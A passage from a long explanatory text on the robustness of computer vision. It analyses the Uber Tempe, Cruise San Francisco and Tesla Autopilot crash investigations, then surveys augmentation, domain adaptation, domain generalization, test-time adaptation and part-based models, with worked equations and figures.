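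Perception failed twice here, first by misidentifying the lane and then by failing to detect the barrier. The later stages worked as designed. The car steered accurately along the lane that perception had identified, and it accelerated because the way ahead seemed clear. A short stretch of the triangle looks like a lane, with a line on each side and smooth tarmac between them. To tell the two apart, a program has to use the wider scene, such as where the lines lead.

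### A changing label in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the sensors worked and that the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

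| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label | Predicted path and response |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
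| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
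| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car began slowing slightly about 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path.

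Whenever the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. That left it with a single position, so it couldn't calculate her speed or direction. This happened repeatedly as she walked towards the car's path.

A program that simply extended her path in a straight line could have predicted the danger almost four seconds ahead. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane to the left of the car's. That lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at 1.5 metres a second, an assumed but ordinary walking pace, she would cross it in just under three seconds and enter the car's lane with about a second left.

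Keeping her past positions might still not have been enough. When the label stayed the same for two readings in a row, the software had some history to use, but it predicted that she would travel along the lane because it had assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a cyclist based on the wrong label.

Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the label might not have helped, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a marked crossing. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from the person's observed velocity, but only if it kept detecting the person and labelling them a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they sometimes met people crossing outside marked crossings.

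The NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label partly to the lack of a crossing, but it doesn't explain how her location affected the classifier. If the classifier used crossings as a cue for pedestrians, that would be a shortcut like using grass to recognise cows. The bicycle at her side may also have confused it. The report doesn't contain enough detail about the classifier to determine whether either explanation is correct.

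The planning stage added to the danger by holding back braking for one second after the software detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a collision was unavoidable after the delay, the software would slow the car only gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

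By then, Uber's braking limits meant the car could slow only slightly before impact. The software capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. By a rough calculation, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph if braking could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed. The best chance to avoid the crash had come earlier, when the software had detected her but not identified her as a hazard.

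Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber tested a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. That version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have begun braking more than four seconds before it. The result suggests that the fault could be corrected, but it comes from Uber's own simulation of a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence about how the software would handle other unusual road users.

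### A misjudged collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

In a recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise said its software had mistaken the crash for a collision with the side of the car. The robotaxi would stay where it was after some collisions and move out of traffic after others. Pulling over can make sense after a minor sideswipe because it clears the lane, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car.

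Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that a camera on the robotaxi's left side had recorded the woman's legs. The software stopped tracking her after the impact, so the failure began in perception. The planner then selected a manoeuvre for the wrong kind of collision. A driving system's fallback manoeuvres can therefore depend on the perception that has just failed. California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers later in October, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

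### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA looked for patterns across crashes in a larger investigation of Autopilot, known as EA22002. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes, mostly between 2018 and August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the evidence was unclear.

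In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal. In another 145, the car lost grip, typically on a wet road. In 111 others, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with at least ten seconds. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight cases.

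In July 2023, a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. The crash closely resembled those in Florida, although it happened seven years after Williston and newer Teslas used different hardware and software. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

NHTSA doesn't separate crashes in which the software missed an obstacle from those in which it detected the obstacle but planned badly, so the figure of 211 is not a count of perception failures. The figure also can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police. The review also leaves out cases in which Autopilot braked successfully.

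### Drivers, brakes and company practice

According to the official findings, human behaviour contributed substantially to these crashes. For Williston, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. In Mountain View, the driver was probably playing a game on his phone, and the cushion in front of the barrier had not been repaired since an earlier crash.

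The Uber operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

Uber had also removed other protections. A few months earlier, it had stopped putting a second employee in each test car. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely checked it. Uber also switched off the Volvo's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

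Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk to see what its own system would have done. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo's system. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran track tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially.

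The Volvo results support the case against Uber's management, but they are also evidence against Uber's perception software. A braking system already on sale could apparently recognise the danger in time, while the experimental software that replaced it could not. Disabling the braking system made the perception error more dangerous but did not cause it.

NHTSA's investigation of the Autopilot crashes focused on how the system kept drivers attentive. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with suitable records, the driver either did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot monitored drivers weakly while letting them use it in too many situations. To address these concerns, Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 covering every model equipped with Autopilot.

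The crashes in Williston, Mountain View and Tempe each required both an error by the software and a failure by the person supervising it. The two are connected, since research cited by the NTSB shows that people monitor automation poorly and become worse at noticing its failures when those failures are rare.

Better perception can therefore make a supervised car more dangerous, at least for a time. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver catches 99 per cent of those misses. One hazard in 100,000 then leads to a crash. If engineers improve the software so that it misses one in 10,000, but the driver becomes less attentive and catches only half of the misses, the crash rate rises to one in 20,000. This is why a company can't assume that a human supervisor will make up for weak perception.

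Who is responsible for a crash is a separate question from whether the vision system is robust. An alert driver in Williston could have prevented the collision, but the software would still have failed to detect a trailer in clear daylight. The Cruise robotaxi had nobody at the wheel to stop the car when the software lost track of the woman beneath it.

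## Training and adapting models for new conditions, 2016 to 2026

Nobody can photograph and label every combination of road, weather and camera fault that a car might encounter. Researchers have tried four ways to handle conditions missing from a network's labelled training images. Data augmentation alters the training images to add variety. Domain adaptation also trains the network on unlabelled images from the new conditions. Domain generalization trains on labelled images from several sources, in the hope that what works for all of them will also work for a new source. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled images it receives in use.

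### Mixing simple image changes

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that training on one kind of noise rarely helps with another. In *AugMix* (2019), Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tried to stop networks from memorising particular distortions by applying a new random mixture of changes to an image each time the network trained on it.

AugMix starts with simple operations, such as rotating a photograph, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of brightness levels. It picks one to three of them at random and applies them in sequence, which makes a chain. It runs three chains $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ on the same photograph $x$, averages the results with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and then blends that average with the original:

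$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

If the original's weight $m$ is 0.4 and the chains have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40 per cent of the final image and the three altered versions make up 30, 18 and 12 per cent. Long chains of operations can make an object unrecognisable. Blending the results of several short chains adds variety while keeping the image close to the original.

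AugMix makes two such mixtures of each photograph and adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network for treating the three images differently. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the label probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, and let $M$ be their average. The consistency loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\text{KL}[p_1\|M]+\text{KL}[p_2\|M]+\text{KL}[p_3\|M]\big)$$

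where $\text{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a network with two labels gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both mixtures, the divergence is about 0.05. It is zero when all three agree. Training minimises the usual loss on the original plus a multiple of this divergence.

On ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4. It also lowered the error on clean photographs from 23.9 to 22.4 per cent, whereas adversarial training usually raises it. To avoid training the network on the test's own corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues used no noise or blur and left out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. Their baseline error of 80.6 was higher than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported for ResNet-50. Measured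 from the lower figure, the gain is 8.3 points instead of 12.2.

Most of the improvement came from varying the training images. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a standard network had an error rate of 26.9 per cent. Training with random chains of augmentations lowered this to 17.0 per cent, mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2. Adding stylised photographs to AugMix further lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, to 64.9, but raised the error rate on uncorrupted images to 25.2 per cent.

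Excluding a test's corruptions from training does not guarantee that a method will work on all other corruptions. Mintun and colleagues reported in 2021 that augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble the augmentations, and that several leading methods did worse on a new set of corruptions chosen to look different from those in the original test.

### Copying a network that sees clean images

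Training on mild random changes prepares a network poorly for an image with most of its pixels missing. Alexis and colleagues train a separate network for each severe distortion, using knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They start with two copies of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and calculates how heavily to weigh the other patches when processing each one. One copy, the teacher, receives the clean photograph and never changes. The other, the student, receives a distorted version and learns to produce the same internal signals as the teacher.

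The student has to match three things: the teacher's summary of the whole image, its description of each patch, and the pattern of attention it uses to form the summary. The loss adds up the mismatches:

$$L=L_{\text{summary}}+L_{\text{patch}}+50\,L_{\text{attention}}$$

The factor of 50 compensates for the smaller size of the attention term. This stage needs clean photographs that a program can distort, but no labels. The researchers then train the student on labelled distorted images. They compare this method with ordinary retraining of the same transformer and with an earlier method that distils the vision-language model CLIP. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 ImageNet classes.

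| Distortion | Ordinary retraining | Earlier CLIP-based method | New distillation method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 per cent of pixels missing | 78.26 | 83.92 | 81.94 |
| Strong noise | 82.56 | 77.49 | 84.64 |
| Strong blur | 80.08 | 78.68 | 83.94 |

Ordinary retraining is the fairer comparison, because the CLIP-based method used a different type of network. The advantage was sometimes larger on other kinds of image. On microscope images of tissue with 90 per cent of the pixels missing, for example, distillation raised tumour classification accuracy from 56.20 to 76.03 per cent.

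In all these tests, the network was trained on the same type of distortion it was tested on. It still outperformed ordinary retraining when the distortion was stronger than in training, but the researchers have not yet built a single network for unknown or mixed distortions. A car may encounter rain, darkness and a dirty lens at the same time, and its software would first have to select which network to use.

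### Effective robustness

Better scores on artificially corrupted images matter most if they carry over to unaltered photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do, using 204 ImageNet models, including 86 designed or trained to be robust.

They first had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, so they fitted a trend like the one Recht and colleagues had found to the results of 78 standard models. The trend gives $\beta(a)$, the expected accuracy on shifted data for a model with ordinary accuracy $a$. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected result:

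$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{usual}}(f)\big)$$

If the trend predicts 64 per cent and a model scores 66 per cent, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points. A new model that is more accurate on both tests, but only by as much as the trend predicts, has an effective robustness of zero.

A model can gain effective robustness and still become less useful. One test scores each model by its worst answer among nearly identical video frames. On this test, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were that much more accurate than the trend predicts for models with the same ordinary accuracy. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ResNet-50 networks, because their ordinary accuracy was so much lower. Taori and colleagues therefore require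 a useful method to improve both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted images.

Robustness to synthetic image changes was a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Among nonstandard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the repeat of the ImageNet test. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05, which means there was almost no linear relation. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over all of them, but training on these corruptions did not make models noticeably more robust to natural shifts.

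Training on much larger datasets was the main exception, but at best it only narrowed the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so quantity alone was not enough. Training on subsets as small as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. This suggests that variety matters more than the number of similar images, although the experiment did not test datasets larger than ImageNet.

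The result also depends on which natural shift is tested. On ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, a combination of AugMix and a related augmentation method had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Paintings differ from photographs mostly in texture and style, which augmentation can imitate more easily than unusual poses and settings, such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. Artificial corruptions are still worth testing because cameras produce noise and blur, but a high score on them is weak evidence about performance under other conditions.

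### Aligning features between two domains

Engineers often have plenty of unlabelled images from the new conditions. For instance, a company with labelled daytime photographs can easily record a few nights of driving, but labelling the new images is expensive. Domain adaptation uses the labelled images, called the source domain, together with the unlabelled images from the new conditions, called the target domain.

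*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes an influential method, DANN. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers called features. A label predictor uses the features to name the object, and a domain classifier uses them to guess whether the image came from the source or target domain. The label predictor and the domain classifier both learn to make fewer errors, while the feature extractor learns to help the label predictor and make the domain classifier fail. If it succeeds, the features no longer show whether a photograph was taken by day or by night.

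With $L_y$ for the label loss and $L_d$ for the domain classifier's loss, the three parts work on one quantity:

$$E=\frac1n\sum_{\text{source}}L_y-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{\text{source}}L_d+\frac1{n'}\sum_{\text{target}}L_d\right)$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of source and target images, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The feature extractor and label predictor are trained to minimize $E$, and the domain classifier is trained to maximize it. Ganin and colleagues did this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves features unchanged in the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation then updates the feature extractor in the direction that makes the domain classifier less accurate.

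The method follows from a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it limits the error on the target, $\varepsilon_T$:

$$\varepsilon_T\le\varepsilon_S+\tfrac12 d+\varepsilon^*$$

The first term is the error on the source domain. The second, $d$, measures how well a classifier could tell the domains apart, and $\varepsilon^*$ is the lowest combined error a single classifier could reach on both domains. DANN reduces the first two terms.

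In one demonstration, Ganin and colleagues trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. DANN classified every rotated point correctly, while an ordinary network misclassified some. DANN also improved considerably on the best earlier results for a standard set of photographs of office objects.

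### How aligned features can mismatch classes

DANN adapts well from plain handwritten digits to the same digits on photographic backgrounds. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes this success to the digit's shape being the only useful signal common to both domains, so that aligning the features also aligns the classes. DANN failed to adapt from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

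Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how perfect alignment can go wrong. Suppose each image is a single number. Source images are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are cats. Target images are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are cats. The rest are dogs. A classifier that answers "cat" for everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain.

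Now suppose that the feature extractor adds 1 to every source image and subtracts 1 from every target image. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But a source cat at −0.3 and a target dog at 1.7 both end up at 0.7. Whatever a classifier answers at any point, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T=1$$

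A network that classifies the source perfectly will therefore misclassify every target image. The theorem still holds, because the alignment has raised $\varepsilon^*$ from 0 to 1. DANN can't measure this increase because it has no target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly argues that removing information to align the domains can add an error that nobody can observe.

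Differences in class frequency cause errors even without such an unlucky transformation. Suppose pedestrians appear in 50 per cent of the source images and 10 per cent of the target images. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict "pedestrian" at the same rate in both. If that rate is 50 per cent, which is correct for the source, the classifier is wrong on at least 40 per cent of the target images. Changing the rate can at best move some of these errors to the source, so the two error rates always add up to at least 40 per cent.

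Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers features that are only partly aligned:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{\text{labels}}-d_{\text{features}}\big)^2$$

The two distances are square roots of Jensen-Shannon divergences between the domains, and the limit applies when the class proportions differ at least as much as the features do. The limit can be far too low, as the paper acknowledges. In the pedestrian example it is about 7 per cent, while counting the answers gives 40. But it does show that reducing the difference between the features can increase error when class proportions differ.

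Their experiments with three sets of digits fit this explanation. DANN's accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten rounds of training, then declined while its accuracy on the source kept rising. An engineer without target labels would not see the decline or know when to stop training.

Later methods try to align each class separately. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) describes the objection that a single domain classifier matches the two sets of images as a whole and ignores the clusters within them. Pei and colleagues responded in 2018 with a separate domain classifier for each class. Their method relies on the network's own predictions as target labels, so a wrong prediction can pull an image towards the wrong class. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) considers it an open problem to determine when methods can match class proportions without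 target labels.

### Learning from several domains

In domain generalization, engineers have no images from the new conditions. They have labelled images from several other domains, such as different cities or cameras, and can look for cues that work in all of them.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. It splits a network into features $\Phi$ and a final classifier $w$. If $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$, IRM solves

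$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{where } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\,\cdot\circ\Phi)\text{ in every domain } e$$

The condition requires the same final classifier to be the best possible one for those features in every domain. In the cow and camel example, suppose the background indicates the right animal in 95 per cent of photographs at one site and 80 per cent at another, while the animal's shape is right 75 per cent of the time at both. A classifier that uses the background should be 95 per cent confident at the first site and 80 per cent at the second, so no single classifier is best for both. One that uses shape should be 75 per cent confident everywhere, which satisfies the condition. It still scores 75 per cent at a new site where the background is right only 10 per cent of the time.

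The exact condition is too hard to impose on a large network. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that measures whether scaling the network's scores up or down would reduce the loss in each domain:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\,\Phi)\big\|^2_{\,w=1}\Big)$$

In the example, a classifier that relies on the background could lower its loss by producing larger scores at the first site and smaller ones at the second, so it receives a penalty.

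IRM can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut's reliability differs between training domains. If the background predicted the correct label 95 per cent of the time at both sites, it would look as reliable as any true feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that even in a simple linear model, IRM can fail when there are too few training domains for the number of misleading features. With more complicated networks, it can fail badly on test data that differ too much from the training domains.

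Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, has a different aim. Engineers divide the training images into groups $g$, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and train for the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Suppose the typical group makes up 95 per cent of the images and has an average loss of 0.1, while the other 5 per cent have an average loss of 2. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, which is about 0.2, while group DRO minimizes the highest group average, which is 2. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and, after every step, raises the weights of groups with high losses so that they have more influence on the next step.

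Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that group DRO alone is not enough for a large network, because the network can memorise every training image and reach almost zero loss in all groups. Training then has almost no loss left to reduce, even if the network still fails on new images of cows on sand. Accuracy on the worst group was much better when they combined group DRO with stronger limits on the network's weights or stopped training early. The method also requires someone to name the groups beforehand, so it does not help with a group that nobody thought of.

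By 2020 researchers had published many such algorithms, but had often compared them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them fairly, with the same network design and the same amount of tuning for every method. Its datasets include photographs and sketches of the same objects, and camera-trap pictures from different sites. Taori and colleagues report that ordinary training did as well as or better than the eight specialised algorithms in the comparison.

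Part of the problem was choosing among trained networks. Every method has settings to tune, and a researcher who tunes them on images from the test domain uses information that would not be available in a real deployment. Choosing with images from the training domains avoids this, but it can favour a network that relies on shortcuts specific to those domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete unless it specifies how to make this choice.

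After DomainBed, a new method has to beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Many published gains had been measured against a weaker baseline. The result doesn't show that the theory behind IRM or group DRO is wrong. Either can help when the domains or groups reveal which cue is misleading, as in the cow example. But the datasets in DomainBed differ in many ways at once, and a handful of domains may not be enough to separate reliable cues from unreliable ones.

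### Adapting during use

Stanley, the robot car that kept relearning the colour of the road, used its lasers to label new examples as it drove. A network with only a camera has no such source of labels. Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the network's own confidence instead. For each batch of new images, it tries to lower the entropy of the label probabilities $p_k$:

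$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a network's prediction is. With two labels, it is 0.69 when the probabilities are 50 and 50 per cent, 0.33 when they are 90 and 10 per cent, and zero when the network is certain. Confident predictions tend to be more accurate than uncertain ones, so Wang and colleagues expected that making the network more confident would also make it more accurate.

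Changing every weight on the basis of unlabelled images would be risky, so Tent changes only the normalisation layers. These layers keep a network's internal signals in a standard range. For each signal $h$, batch normalisation computes

$$\hat h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift learned in training. A standard network keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training images. If fog weakens a signal everywhere, those values no longer fit. Tent recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch, then uses backpropagation to adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ so that the entropy falls. On ImageNet-C this gave the lowest error that anyone had reported at the time.

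Lower entropy does not always mean better answers. With two labels, let $s$ be the network's score and $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$ the probability of the first label. Then

$$\frac{dH}{ds}=-s\,p\,(1-p)$$

so reducing the entropy raises a positive score and lowers a negative one. On a single image, this only strengthens the answer that the network already prefers, right or wrong. Tent can correct errors because all images share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so changes driven by the images that the network gets right may also help with the others. If too many of the answers are wrong, the same process spreads the errors. In the extreme case, the network labels every image "car" with complete certainty. The entropy is then zero, and Tent has no reason to change anything.

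Batch normalisation adds to the danger. A small batch gives unreliable estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and a mixed batch can give values that suit none of its images. If a signal averages 2 at night and 6 by day, an even mixture has a mean of 4. Subtracting it leaves the night images averaging −2 and the day images +2, when both should be near zero. If a batch from a busy crossing consists almost entirely of pedestrians, subtracting the mean removes much of the signal that identifies them. Tent also carries its changes from one batch to the next, so adjustments made in a dark tunnel can still affect the network when the car comes out.

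Niu and colleagues confirmed in 2023 that small batches, mixed shifts and changing class proportions can all make methods like Tent fail. Networks that normalise each image separately were more stable but could still end up giving the same answer for every image. Niu and colleagues reduced this risk by ignoring images that would cause unusually large and unreliable updates.

### Adapting vision-language models

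Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, adapted these ideas to CLIP. CLIP turns an image and a description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The researchers found that corruption makes the embeddings of different images more alike, whether or not the images show the same kind of object. They call this variance collapse. The important quantity is the spread between classes,

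$$V_{\text{inter}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|^2$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\bar z_c$ the average embedding of class $c$, and $\bar z$ the overall average. Across 76 combinations of corruption and severity, this spread had a correlation of 0.98 with CLIP's accuracy.

Bao and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model in which every embedding has the same length. If fog adds the same strong signal to every image, that signal takes up part of the length and leaves less for the signal that distinguishes a cat from a dog. Suppose the class signal and the background each contribute 4 units of squared length, so the class signal makes up half the total. If a corruption adds 8 units, the class signal's share falls to a quarter.

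Mint tries to increase the spread between classes again. It has no true labels, so it uses CLIP's guesses. For each batch, it takes these steps:

1. It adds the new embeddings to running averages for each guessed class and for all images so far.
2. It calculates how to change the normalisation layers so that each embedding moves towards its class average and away from the overall average.
3. It averages this change with those from earlier batches, makes one update, and moves the embeddings of the descriptions slightly towards the class averages.
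4. It classifies the images, then restores the original network but keeps the running averages.

The running averages make Mint less dependent on batch size. In a batch of 20 images from 1,000 classes, most classes that appear at all will appear only once, so the batch alone provides almost no information about the class averages. CLIP's normalisation layers also work on one image at a time, which avoids calculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a mixed batch. Restoring the network after each batch prevents bad updates from building up in its weights, although mistaken guesses remain in the running averages.

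The adaptation method Mint raised the accuracy of a large CLIP model from 39.6 to 47.0 per cent on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, using batches of 20 images. The best competing method reached 43.9 per cent. When Mint processed one image at a time, it scored 45.8 per cent. On another test, Mint took 67 seconds to process 10,000 images, compared with 21 seconds for CLIP without adaptation and about 50 minutes for the most accurate competing method.

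Mint was not the best method for every corruption. On low-contrast images from CIFAR-10, it scored 76.9 per cent, while a method that averages several altered copies of each image scored 81.2. The main tests also adapted CLIP to one corruption at a time, which is easier than adapting to changing conditions, such as when a car drives in and out of rain. Mint's theoretical guarantee holds only if CLIP's predictions depend more on the object than on the background or the noise. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, about 60 per cent of those predictions were wrong before adaptation, and 53 per cent were still wrong afterwards.

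## Models built on parts, three-dimensional shape and image generation, from 2018

Augmentation and adaptation keep the standard network but change its training images or adjust its weights. Some researchers think the model itself has to change, and they have built models that represent an object's parts, its three-dimensional shape or the way its image forms.

### The argument for parts

Yuille and Liu argued for such models in 2018, starting from the combinatorial count described earlier:

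1. Objects, viewpoints, lighting and occlusion combine in too many ways for any dataset to represent.
2. A standard deep network resembles a dictionary of image templates. It can interpolate between patterns in its training images but can't go far beyond them.
3. It will therefore fail on many new combinations, however large the dataset.
4. People also see far too few images to cover these combinations, yet they cope with new ones, so a solution exists.
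5. Scenes consist of objects, and objects of parts, arranged according to rules. A model can learn the parts and rules from limited data and apply them to combinations it has never met.

A program that recognises the 26 letters separately can read all of the about 12 million possible five-letter strings. The letters become harder to read when they overlap, because the program must work out that one letter hides part of another. Yuille and Liu cite work on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs, in which a model built on parts did much better than deep networks.

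They also describe a case in which researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in a jungle. A deep network then labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird, presumably because people hold guitars more often than monkeys do, and birds are common in jungles. A model that recognised each object from its own parts would depend less on such associations.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. Yuille and Liu offer it only as a rough picture, and they mention that units inside trained networks often respond to object parts, even though the training data didn't label the parts. Larger networks trained on more varied data might therefore learn parts and rules by themselves. Yuille and Liu leave open whether networks can learn to separate the properties of a scene. They also admit that models built on parts are hard to train, since researchers don't agree on what form the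 rules should take.

### Compositional Networks

*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) built parts into a network to help it recognise partly hidden objects. The model kept the early layers of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and replaced its final classifier.

The early layers turn a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one region. The researchers grouped similar vectors from the training images into clusters, many of which matched recognisable parts, such as the top of a bicycle wheel. The centre of each cluster serves as a part detector. Each class has four spatial templates, which record how likely each part is at each position. Each template covers roughly one viewing direction, since a car looks different from the front and from the side. An outlier model describes the features found in photographs that contain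 none of the objects.

At each position $p$, the network calculates how well the features fit template $m$ of class $y$, written $E^m_{y,p}$, and how well they fit the outlier model, written $O_p$. It keeps the higher value, adds up the results and takes the best template:

$$s_y=\max_m\sum_p\max\big(E^m_{y,p},\,O_p\big)$$

Suppose a bush hides half of a car in an image with four positions. The car template scores 8 at each of the two visible positions and 1 at each of the two hidden ones, for a total of 18. A bus template fits moderately well at all four positions and scores 5 at each, so it would win with 20. If the outlier model scores 3 at every position, its score replaces the car template's two 1s. The hidden half then counts less against the car, which wins with 22.

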